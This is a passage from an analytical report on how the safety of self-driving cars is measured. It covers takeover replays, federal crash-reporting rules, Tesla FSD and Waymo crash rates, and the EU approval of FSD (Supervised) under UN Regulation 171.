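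The severity estimates are also incomplete because Waymo simulated only the first impact, not a second one after a car spins into another lane. Schwall and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because 95% of comparable fatal crashes between vehicles had no second impact more severe than the first.

Developers can test parts of a simulator against reality. For its scripted collision tests, Waymo compares simulated results with test-track runs of the same software before it starts driverless operations, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Track tests are a good check on braking distances and software timing, but they cannot show how another road user would have reacted in a specific encounter on a public road.

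### What the cameras would have seen

Once the simulated car leaves the path the operator drove, the recorded sensor data no longer match its position. A difference of a few inches may not matter, but if the operator braked and the simulated car keeps going, the software needs images from places the real car never was.

Developers can generate such images with a world model, a neural network that predicts video of the road ahead for a given path. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested whether these models can predict crashes. Researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions and gave each model a single frame and the path the camera car then took. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes.

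In the other scenes, the models generated escapes that would not have been possible. Often the camera car slowed down despite its prescribed path, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle faded from view. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which people nearly always resolve a conflict before it becomes a crash. A fleet with good supervisors would produce this kind of data too, because every successful takeover adds another example of a conflict that ends safely.

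The researchers' own model, trained partly on accident videos, produced a collision in 86% of the scenes. Its training videos came from the same collection as the test scenes, which gave it an advantage. It also produced false collisions in 8% of crash-free clips from that collection and in no more than 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset.

Even if a simulator showed a false collision in only 1% of harmless takeovers, that rate would be too high for replaying every takeover. If one takeover in 1,000 would have ended in a collision, the simulator would show about ten false collisions for each real one. Engineers would have to review every simulated collision or replay only takeovers that already looked dangerous.

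### Dangers that nobody interrupted

A replay starts from a takeover, so, like an intervention count, it leaves out errors that the supervisor missed and that ended harmlessly.

Developers can look for these cases separately by searching the logs for close calls with no takeover. Waymo's current criterion includes near-collisions, which should recover some of them. But because no one took over, analysts have no human action to remove in the simulation and have to change something else, such as how quickly the other driver braked.

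Simulations can also start from human drivers' crashes instead of takeovers. Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from between 2008 and 2017 and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. This tests the software in situations known to be deadly, even if no supervisor ever met them. It cannot reveal mistakes that only software would make, such as braking for an object that does not exist.

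### Applying the method to FSD (Supervised)

Tesla does not appear to have published a replay analysis of FSD (Supervised) takeovers. None of the eight studies in Tesla's European dossier is described as one. On its public safety page, Tesla compares the crash rate of cars driven with FSD (Supervised) to that of manually driven Teslas and to US averages. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk has internal data on disengagements but refuses to share it.

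Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla FSD Safety Analysis* (2022), an outside analysis, counted "likely collisions", cases in which FSD would almost certainly have hit something if the driver had not intervened. The count relied on human judgment, not simulation, and the software it covers is now several generations old.

A real replay would need recordings from the car's cameras and motion sensors before and after each takeover, the exact software version, and a simulator that can generate new camera views. Only Tesla has the software. Outsiders could record how fast the gap to the car ahead was closing, but Wang and Zhou caution that a falling time to collision does not prove a crash was unavoidable. Time to collision assumes constant speeds, but the car may already have been braking.

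The missing number is the share of takeovers that would have ended in contact. Volunteers using version 14 reported one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles. The estimated rate of prevented contacts depends almost entirely on what share is applied to that figure:

| Share that would have ended in contact | Contacts prevented by drivers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 per 195,000 miles |
| 5% | 1 per 39,000 miles |
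| 19%, as in Google's 2015 replays | 1 per 10,350 miles |
| 100%, as Elluswamy's target assumes | 1 per 1,950 miles |

If about 1.4% of interventions prevented a contact, drivers would be preventing one contact per 141,000 miles. The National Safety Council estimates that human-driven vehicles are involved in crashes of any kind at the same rate. Without a supervisor, FSD would then do worse than that benchmark, because it would have these contacts in addition to the crashes that already happen under supervision. The comparison is rough, because a simulated contact can be too slight to count as a crash and the volunteers are not typical owners.

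Tesla could estimate the share of critical takeovers that would have ended in contact by replaying a random sample. If it replayed 10,000 and found 140 contacts, the 95% range would be about 1.2% to 1.6%. At the volunteers' rate, a fleet driving 35 million miles a day would produce about 18,000 critical takeovers, so Tesla could collect the sample in less than a day. It would also need to replay some takeovers that owners had labeled as navigation or parking, because drivers often choose the wrong label. With samples that large, the main uncertainty would come from the simulator. Outsiders could judge the result only if Tesla also published how often its simulator misses real crashes and produces false ones.

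## What crash records show about supervised and driverless cars

Replays estimate the collisions that supervisors prevented, while crash records contain the collisions that happened. These records measure the software and driver together when a car is supervised, and the car and any remote help it receives when it is driverless.

### The federal reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. The current rules, in *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. They apply to crashes on US public roads if a Level 2 system or an automated driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts.

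| Outcome of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Monthly report |

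The number of crash reports can't show whether supervised Teslas or robotaxis crash more often, because their makers and operators report under different rules. If a Tesla using FSD (Supervised) slides into a ditch and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla does not have to report the crash. A robotaxi company would have to report a crash in which its car knocked over a trash can and did $50 of damage.

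Many robotaxi crash reports describe very light contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of the crashes it reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 report from Dallas in which a Tesla robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. The federal data list this as a crash with a hospital visit because one of the two riders claimed to have sought medical care.

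NHTSA's category of automated driving systems includes both driverless cars and prototypes with a safety operator aboard, so one company's total can mix crashes that an operator had a chance to prevent with crashes of driverless cars.

### What the reports leave out

The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove, so the reports lack the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent in July, NHTSA itself had to ask Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, separated into FSD, Autopilot, manual driving and other modes.

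The count also depends on how a company learns of crashes. A company must report a crash once it receives notice from any source, such as the car's data, a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. A carmaker whose cars transmit crash data will learn of many crashes that a competitor without such data never hears about, so it will report more even if its cars are equally safe.

Tesla collects a lot of data from its cars, but according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it described limits in its data and labeling that prevented it from identifying FSD crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting during part of the period it examined. Tesla reported one fatal crash, which happened on November 28, 2023, seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The reporting deadline runs from the date a company receives notice of a crash,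 so the delay alone does not prove a violation.

NHTSA says that companies sometimes misclassified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse, in reports under earlier versions of the order, and that it is working with them to correct those reports. Comparisons over time are also harder because the 2025 amendment significantly eased some reporting duties, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

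Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the system version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and parts of the written account. Without the version, readers may be unable to tell whether a report concerns Autopilot or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more fatal crashes in the federal filings in November and questions how much the public can learn from redacted records.

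A crash report does not establish the cause of the crash either. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car was thought to be using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving such systems. A month later, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) also says the driver overrode the system. Pressing the accelerator is an intervention in the broad sense, and in this case it appears to have caused the crash.

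### Tesla's crash rates with FSD (Supervised)

Tesla has the mileage data missing from the federal reports. In its European safety dossier, it compares crash rates in North America from January to October 2025. As in its European testing, a major crash is one that sets off an airbag or similar restraint, and a minor crash is less severe. The rates below are per million miles, and "manual" means driving a Tesla with active safety features but without FSD.

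| Road class | FSD miles | Major crashes with FSD | Major rate, FSD | Major rate, manual | Minor rate, FSD | Minor rate, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.400 | 0.837 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 million | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.581 | 1.421 |
| Urban collector | 423 million | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.029 | 2.140 |
| Local access | 82 million | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 1.449 | 2.784 |

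On highways, the major crash rate was 45% lower with FSD (95% confidence interval 34% to 54%). Across road types, the reduction ranged from 40% on local roads to 69% on arterials. Differences this large over so many miles are very unlikely to be due to chance.

After adjusting for road type, FSD's major crash rate was 49% lower than manual driving's. FSD had 382 major crashes in 1.91 billion miles, while manual driving's rates on the same mix of roads would have produced about 752 over that distance. Without the adjustment, manual driving had 12,668 major crashes in 24.99 billion miles, and FSD's rate was 61% lower. Part of that difference arises because owners drive 63% of their FSD miles on highways, compared with 46% of their manual miles.

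The choice of baseline matters even more. Tesla also gives crash rates for its cars without active safety features, mainly early Model S and Model X cars, and presents them as the best stand-in for the average vehicle on the road. FSD had 79% fewer major crashes than those cars, with the same correction for road class. Much of that larger reduction may come from automatic braking and other equipment that a modern Tesla has whether FSD is on or off. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company, says Tesla's marketing claims nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The comparison with Teslas that have active safety features supports a roughly twofold difference.

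### Attributing a crash to FSD

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. This keeps a crash from being counted as manual driving because the driver took over or the software shut off at the last second. At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds.

A crash might begin with the software's mistake but happen six seconds after the driver takes control. Tesla would count that crash as manual, although the federal order's 30-second window would cover it. NHTSA chose 15 seconds for one of its own investigations. A longer window includes more crashes that began with a software mistake, but also more that happened after the driver had fully regained control.

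The five-second rule is unlikely to explain Tesla's whole result. It would account for the full 49% difference only if Tesla had assigned about 350 FSD crashes to manual driving, nearly as many as it counted for FSD. The rule can also make FSD look worse, because it counts a crash as an FSD crash even if the driver caused it by flooring the accelerator while FSD was active.

Tesla froze the data in October 2025 for an audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Over several months, the two organizations checked which mode each car was in, removed duplicate crashes and compared the records with vehicle data. The audit makes the crash counts more credible, but it does not make the drives with and without FSD comparable.

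### Differences between FSD and manual miles

Tesla cannot adjust its fleet-wide figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so it calls the results "observational associations" rather than estimates of what FSD causes.

Driving conditions can greatly affect crash rates. European Tesla owners driving manually on highways had 0.117 major crashes per million miles, 45% fewer than their North American counterparts. This matches the reduction Tesla reports for FSD on North American highways. Europe differs from North America in many ways, but the comparison shows that differences in roads, traffic and drivers can nearly halve the crash rate without any change in automation.

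FSD could have a lower crash rate without making driving safer if drivers used it mostly in easy conditions. Suppose Teslas have 0.1 major crashes per million highway miles in easy conditions and 0.5 in hard ones, whether or not FSD is on. The manual rate will be about 0.213 if 28% of manual miles are in hard conditions, and FSD's rate will be 0.118 if only 4.5% of its miles are. To produce that difference, drivers would have to avoid using FSD in hard conditions very consistently. That seems unlikely, but a weaker tendency to avoid it in those conditions could account for a substantial part of the difference.

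The cars may also differ, because FSD's figures come only from cars with the HW4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older Teslas. Tesla's lane-change study avoids this problem by using only HW4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. In October and November 2025, those cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD, compared with 528 in 106 million manual lane changes.

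That is a 99% reduction, far more than the 52% reduction in minor highway crashes overall. Perhaps FSD is exceptionally good at changing lanes, but the counting method may also contribute. If a driver takes over when a lane change goes wrong and finishes it by hand, a study could classify the lane change as manual. That would remove a dangerous lane change from FSD's record and possibly add a collision to the manual one.

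### Crashes and disengagements over time

Tesla says that both its crash rate and its disengagement rate have fallen, which it takes as evidence that FSD is becoming safer as drivers rely on it more. Its dossier contains no disengagement data, but the crash half of the claim is true off the highway. These are the major crash rates for January to October of each year:

| Road class | 2024 | 2025 | Change | 95% interval for the change |
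|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.101 | 0.118 | +17% | −21% to +75% |
| Arterial | 0.241 | 0.144 | −40% | −71% to +23% |
| Urban collector | 0.672 | 0.383 | −43% | −58% to −22% |
| Local access | 1.039 | 0.597 | −43% | −68% to +4% |

Only the change on urban collectors is statistically significant by itself, though Tesla describes significant decreases across the non-highway road classes. For those classes combined, the major-crash rate fell by about 41%, from 0.58 to 0.34 per million miles, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

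The highway increase is not statistically significant. The 2024 figure is based on 29 crashes, so the change in the true rate could have been anywhere from a fall of a fifth to a rise of three-quarters. Manual highway driving did not improve significantly either.

Even if disengagements fell, that would add little to the crash data, because the cause could be either better software or supervisors who step in less readily.

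Newer federal reports look less favorable. Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes with an airbag deployment from January to September 2026, 536 on highways and 414 elsewhere. Highway crashes were up 160% from a year earlier, and crashes elsewhere were up 186%. Motorhead concludes that crashes grew faster than miles driven.

A shift toward city driving explains little of that increase. If the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42%, the average crash rate would rise by about 7%, based on the 2025 rates. But Motorhead's chart covers Tesla's driver-assistance systems in general, so it may include Autopilot crashes, in which case FSD miles alone would be the wrong denominator. Better reporting could also raise the count, especially since NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla reports crashes properly.

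The federal and company records do not match well even for 2025. Motorhead's growth figures imply about 145 non-highway airbag crashes in the first nine months of that year, while Tesla's data contain 206 major non-highway crashes with FSD over the same months. The federal count uses a longer time window and includes airbags in other vehicles, which should make it higher, but Tesla's count covers all of North America and includes restraints other than airbags. Different road labels might also explain some of the gap. Until someone matches the two lists crash by crash, a rate that divides federal crashes by Tesla's miles will be unreliable.

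### Insurers' comparisons of whole cars

Insurance researchers avoid some of these problems by counting all of a car's crashes, whether or not its automation was on. In 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyzes insurance claims, compared Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation to similar cars without it. Neither found convincing evidence that the automation prevented crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevented.

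Counting this way, no one has to decide who was driving at the moment of impact. It also shows whether drivers are just using the automation on easy roads. If owners use a system for a third of their miles and it halves the risk on those miles, the car's overall crash rate should fall by about a sixth, assuming the risk was similar on all its miles. If the system has no effect and owners turn it on for their safest third, the crash rate with the system on will look low, but the car's overall rate won't change.

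The insurers' results show that a system can steer and control speed for long periods without measurably reducing crashes. They concern older and much simpler systems, so they don't rule out a benefit from FSD (Supervised). Tesla could run a similar test by comparing crash rates over all miles driven in cars with an FSD subscription and in otherwise similar cars without one. It would still have to account for differences between people who buy FSD and people who don't.

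### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

NHTSA looks for defects, and a small number of crashes can reveal one even when a fleet's average record is good. It opened an investigation into Tesla vehicles in October 2024 after four crashes in which glare, fog, dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering nine crashes, one of them fatal. An engineering analysis is required before the agency can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

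NHTSA found that FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. It also found that in other crashes in similar conditions, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has changed the software that detects poor camera visibility. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the change might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

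In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene. As in the Tempe crash, an intervention count could have stayed at zero almost until impact.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), over red-light violations and other illegal maneuvers. It covers about 2.9 million cars. That December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency asked Tesla for information to help assess whether FSD can detect and obey signals, signs and lane markings. According to Electrek, by March 2026 the case involved 58 incidents and NHTSA was running a third inquiry, into Tesla's crash reporting.

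These cases don't establish a crash rate. Nine crashes in billions of miles could be consistent with a low average risk, and investigators may find more crashes because they look harder. But even if the average risk is low, the risk could be high for someone driving into the sun, if that is when the software fails without warning.

### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo provides much better evidence about driverless cars. Its researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing its cars with a human benchmark over 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85%.

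Waymo has since updated the comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The rates below are per million miles, and the counts are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo rate | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
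| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

Even with only three crashes, the comparison of serious injuries shows a clear reduction. The 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%, accounting only for chance and assuming the benchmark is exact. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these reductions do not come from excluding collisions that other drivers caused.

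Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varied by crash type. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes at intersections, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of 48%. A car can avoid pulling out in front of someone, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

An airbag in the Waymo car itself deployed 0.05 times per million driverless miles, while Tesla counted 0.34 major crashes per million non-highway miles with FSD (Supervised). This sevenfold gap does not compare the two systems fairly, because Waymo chooses its service areas and Tesla also counts crashes that deploy restraints other than airbags. Even so, having a person ready to take over does not guarantee a lower crash rate than driving with nobody at the wheel.

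### Disputes over the human benchmark

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human drivers its cars are compared with. The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, and Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It excludes freeways, so the comparison provides little evidence about the safety of a coast-to-coast freeway trip.

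NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. If some of those crashes also go unreported, its advantage in those categories is larger than the table shows.

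Reporting may also vary by city. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, but Waymo's rates in the two cities differ little, at 0.67 and 0.56. San Francisco's streets may be much harder for people than for Waymo's cars, or the police there may record more minor injuries. Waymo accepts that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit every city. Its smallest reduction in injury crashes, in Los Angeles, is still 65%.

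According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, safety advocates also object that robotaxis drive some miles with nobody aboard, so they have fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its cars can still injure people outside them and that the empty miles are unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The airbag figures support that answer, because the reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, and Waymo says its airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

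Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, also objected that Waymo had driven only about 0.004% of the miles Americans drive in a year. This is a weak argument about injuries, because the precision of a crash rate depends mainly on how many crashes the fleet had and how many were expected. Hundreds of expected crashes are enough, however far the rest of the country drives. The objection is stronger for deaths, which are much rarer.

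Waymo's employees produced these analyses, which is a reason for caution. But Waymo publishes its mileage and identifies the federal reports behind its counts, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. David Zuby, chief research officer at IIHS, praised this openness and said he hoped other companies would do the same.

### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla's robotaxi record is harder to interpret. Its early cars in Austin carried safety monitors, and rides without monitors began in January 2026. Crashes with a monitor aboard belong to the supervised record, so only the other crashes should be divided by Tesla's million unsupervised miles to get a driverless crash rate.

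Remote drivers complicate the count further. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports for its automated driving system in July 2026 and classified one as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead later counted five cases in the federal reports in which remote operators intervened. A crash by a remote driver is partly evidence about remote driving, but the software's need for help is also evidence about the software, and a crash rate alone does not include it.

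On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals. That day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes.

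Cybercabs had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without their mileage, nobody can tell whether that is many. The National Safety Council estimates that human-driven vehicles are involved in a crash of any kind about once every 141,000 miles, or eight times in 1.1 million miles. The Cybercabs seem unlikely to have driven that far, because the fleet is small and new, and all of Tesla's robotaxis together had reached only 1 million unsupervised miles by September. However, the federal reports include very slight contacts, and the council's estimate probably leaves out many contacts of that kind.

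### How severe a crash each record can measure

The usefulness of each crash record depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. When that number is well below one, the absence of crashes is almost no evidence that a fleet is safe.

| Fleet | Miles | Airbag-level crashes expected | Serious-injury crashes expected | Vehicles in fatal crashes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
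| FSD (Supervised), January to October 2025 | 1.91 billion | 752 | – | 32 |
| Waymo without a driver, through June 2026 | 271 million | 437 | 58 | 5 |
| Tesla without supervision, by September 2026 | 1 million | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The airbag figure for FSD comes from manual driving in Teslas with active safety features. The figure for Waymo comes from the company's own benchmark, and the figure for Tesla's driverless cars comes from Waymo's benchmark for Austin. The fatal-crash figures use the national average of one vehicle involved in a fatal crash per 59 million miles, which is only a rough guide for fleets that drive on different roads.

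Tesla's driverless cars have not driven far enough to establish even their rate of airbag-deployment crashes. If they had no such crash in a million miles, the upper bound on their rate would be 3 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 2.32 in Austin. Waymo's record is strong for injuries of any kind, airbag deployments and serious injuries. Its expected number of fatal crashes is only about five, which is too few to detect anything but a very large difference in deaths.

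FSD (Supervised) has driven enough miles for a useful estimate of its fatal-crash rate with a supervisor, but Tesla's comparison doesn't report injuries or deaths separately. The federal reports include deaths and hospital visits but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a rate. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but outsiders could use those figures only if the agency or Tesla published them.

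## What safety standards and approval rules ask for

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the authorities check them afterward. In the European Union, an authority such as RDW must approve a system before customers can use it, so it has to decide without a large crash record from European roads. The main international rule for Level 2 systems relies on tests, audits and checks on the driver, and sets no maximum intervention rate.

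### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which it treats as Level 2. The regulation comes from UNECE, the UN body through which governments agree on common vehicle rules. Before approving a system, an authority audits the manufacturer's documentation and tests the car on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must then monitor the system in use.

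Regulation 171 uses some familiar terms differently. A "driver override" is any action by which the driver temporarily intervenes with the brakes, accelerator, steering or transmission, so it includes the accelerator presses that a log of disengagements would miss. "Driver disengagement" means the system has determined that the driver is currently unable to follow the traffic, make decisions and intervene. The term does not refer to switching off the automation, so a count of driver disengagements under the regulation would be a count of drivers' lapses.

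The regulation treats driver overrides as a safeguard. The driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time, and the manufacturer must allow for the driver's reaction time so that the driver can keep control even if the system fails. Authorities therefore examine whether a driver could intervene safely and do not need to know how often drivers intervene.

The system must also check that the driver is engaged by monitoring their hands, their eyes or both. If the driver ignores its warnings, the system must stop the car. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects physical signs and cannot directly detect when a driver is mentally disengaged. It also warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less.

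Several limits apply to what the car may do:

- It may start a maneuver, such as a lane change, only if it has not detected that the driver is disengaged and is not giving a disengagement warning.
- The driver must have commanded or confirmed the maneuver, or have enough notice to react if the system starts it.
- The manufacturer specifies how much sideways acceleration the car can handle while keeping its lane, up to 3 meters per second squared for passenger cars.
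- The driver must not be able to set a default margin for exceeding the speed limit.

At 50 km/h, a car reaches a lateral acceleration of 3 meters per second squared in a curve with a radius of about 64 meters, so it would have to slow down for a tighter curve.

The original regulation left the detailed rules for system-initiated maneuvers blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists as adopted an amendment that added these rules and allowed some systems to omit reminders to hold the wheel. Governments are still debating how widely to allow these features. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) includes a draft on omitting the reminders on "highway-like" roads, and GlobalAutoRegs also records Norway's reservations about extending hands-off driving and system-initiated maneuvers.

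### Near misses and serious crashes under the regulation

Regulation 171 contains a definition that could serve as a near-miss measure. A "risk of imminent collision" exists when braking at less than 5 meters per second squared could not prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle, the braking a car needs is its speed squared divided by twice the distance:

required braking = v² ÷ 2d

At 50 km/h (13.9 meters per second), the risk becomes imminent when the obstacle is about 19 meters away, because stopping in time would then require braking at 5 meters per second squared. California's new hard-braking reports use the same threshold, but for braking that the car actually performs.

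The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is on and either injures someone enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar protection. Manufacturers must report these collisions to the approval authority and submit periodic reports with specified data, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

Under this definition, a crash counts only if the system is on at the time of the collision. Tesla's crash statistics also include crashes where the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, and the US reporting order uses a 30-second window. If a driver's last-second takeover switches the system off completely, a literal reading of the definition would exclude the crash, even if the software caused it.

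### Article 39 and Tesla's five exemptions

FSD (Supervised) does not meet all the requirements of Regulation 171, so Tesla applied under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technology that conflicts with existing rules. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe, and protects the environment at least as well, as those rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, but EU-wide approval requires the European Commission to authorize it after member states vote. RDW says Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, which allows hands-off driving on motorways.

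Tesla asked for five exemptions from the amended version of Regulation 171:

| Requested exemption | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Start maneuvers and omit reminders to hold the wheel on highways, provided the system can monitor the driver visually | Lane-change collisions, driver fatigue, emergency braking |
| Do the same on other roads | Non-highway lane changes, crash rates, fixed-route tests |
| Start maneuvers regardless of the driver's detected state or any attention warning | Lane-change safety, warnings before lane changes, drivers' checks of traffic |
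| Exceed the regulation's limit on sideways acceleration | Frequency of strong sideways acceleration, roundabout tests |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit surrounding traffic | 708 samples of driving in Europe |

The filing's eight studies cover mileage, surrogate measures, lane changes, driver fatigue, fleet crash rates, test driving in Europe, fixed routes and speed. Only the fixed-route study uses takeovers as its main measure. The filing contains no intervention rate for owners.

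The surrogate measures include automatic emergency braking, which is far more common than a crash. Tesla reports 74% to 84% fewer activations with FSD (Supervised) than in manual driving in North America, depending on road type, and 77% to 97% fewer in Europe. This is useful evidence because a system that often got too close to other vehicles would probably trigger more emergency braking. But the comparison has the same weakness as Tesla's crash rates, since drivers choose when to use the system. A driver who takes over in time may also prevent an activation that the software would have caused.

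Some of the other evidence does not quite match the exemption it supports. Tesla found that strong sideways acceleration, of 3 meters per second squared or more, was 55% to 75% less common with FSD (Supervised) than in manual driving. That shows the system seldom corners hard, but the exemption would allow it to do so, and the frequency of hard cornering is little evidence of how safe it is when it happens. The 98.9% pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests is more relevant, though the system failed about 77 of them.

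Tesla examined speed in 708 randomly selected cases in which the system exceeded the detected limit. The system drove no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic in 98% of high-speed cases, and no faster than the fastest surrounding vehicle in 99.9% of cases. But Article 39 requires a comparison with the safety of the existing rules, and this study does not compare crash risk at the traffic's speed with crash risk at the legal limit.

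The third exemption matters most for supervision because it would let a car start a maneuver while warning the driver to watch the road, when the driver is least likely to catch a mistake. The ordinary rule prevents this. In Tesla's North American study, about 3 million of the 513 million lane changes (0.6%) came within seven seconds after such a warning.

Tesla argues that judging the system only by how it performs maneuvers would be "a fundamental mischaracterization of its safety design", because its safety also depends on driver monitoring, education and the driver's ability to take over. The argument is reasonable for a Level 2 system, because the approval concerns the car and driver together. For the same reason, approval under Article 39 is not evidence that the car could drive safely without a supervisor.

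### What RDW checked

RDW examined Tesla's FSD Supervised for more than 18 months before approving it on April 10, 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent over 3,000 hours testing on tracks and public roads and made more than 1,000 test runs. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers driven with the system in Europe, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis. Electrek reports that the wider program included 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

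The European mileage could not have established equivalent safety by itself, because ordinary Tesla drivers would have had only slightly more than one collision over that distance. RDW therefore also had to rely on events more frequent than collisions and on its own tests. It has not published the test results or the threshold the system had to meet, so outsiders cannot repeat its assessment.

RDW compared Tesla's European test cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have FSD (Supervised). In April, RDW described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. By June, it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. Neither phrase means the system drives more safely than a person.

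The authority also cautions that the European and American versions have different software and are not directly comparable. This limits how much Tesla's North American crash data and the coast-to-coast drives in North America can show about the European system.

According to the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. Nieuws.nl's *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen* (2026) reports that the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, said people could doubt Tesla's claim but that it had played no part in RDW's assessment. RDW also denied that Tesla had provided misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). If the minister is right, a flaw in Tesla's claim would not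 undermine the approval. But outsiders can't easily confirm what RDW relied on, because Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026).

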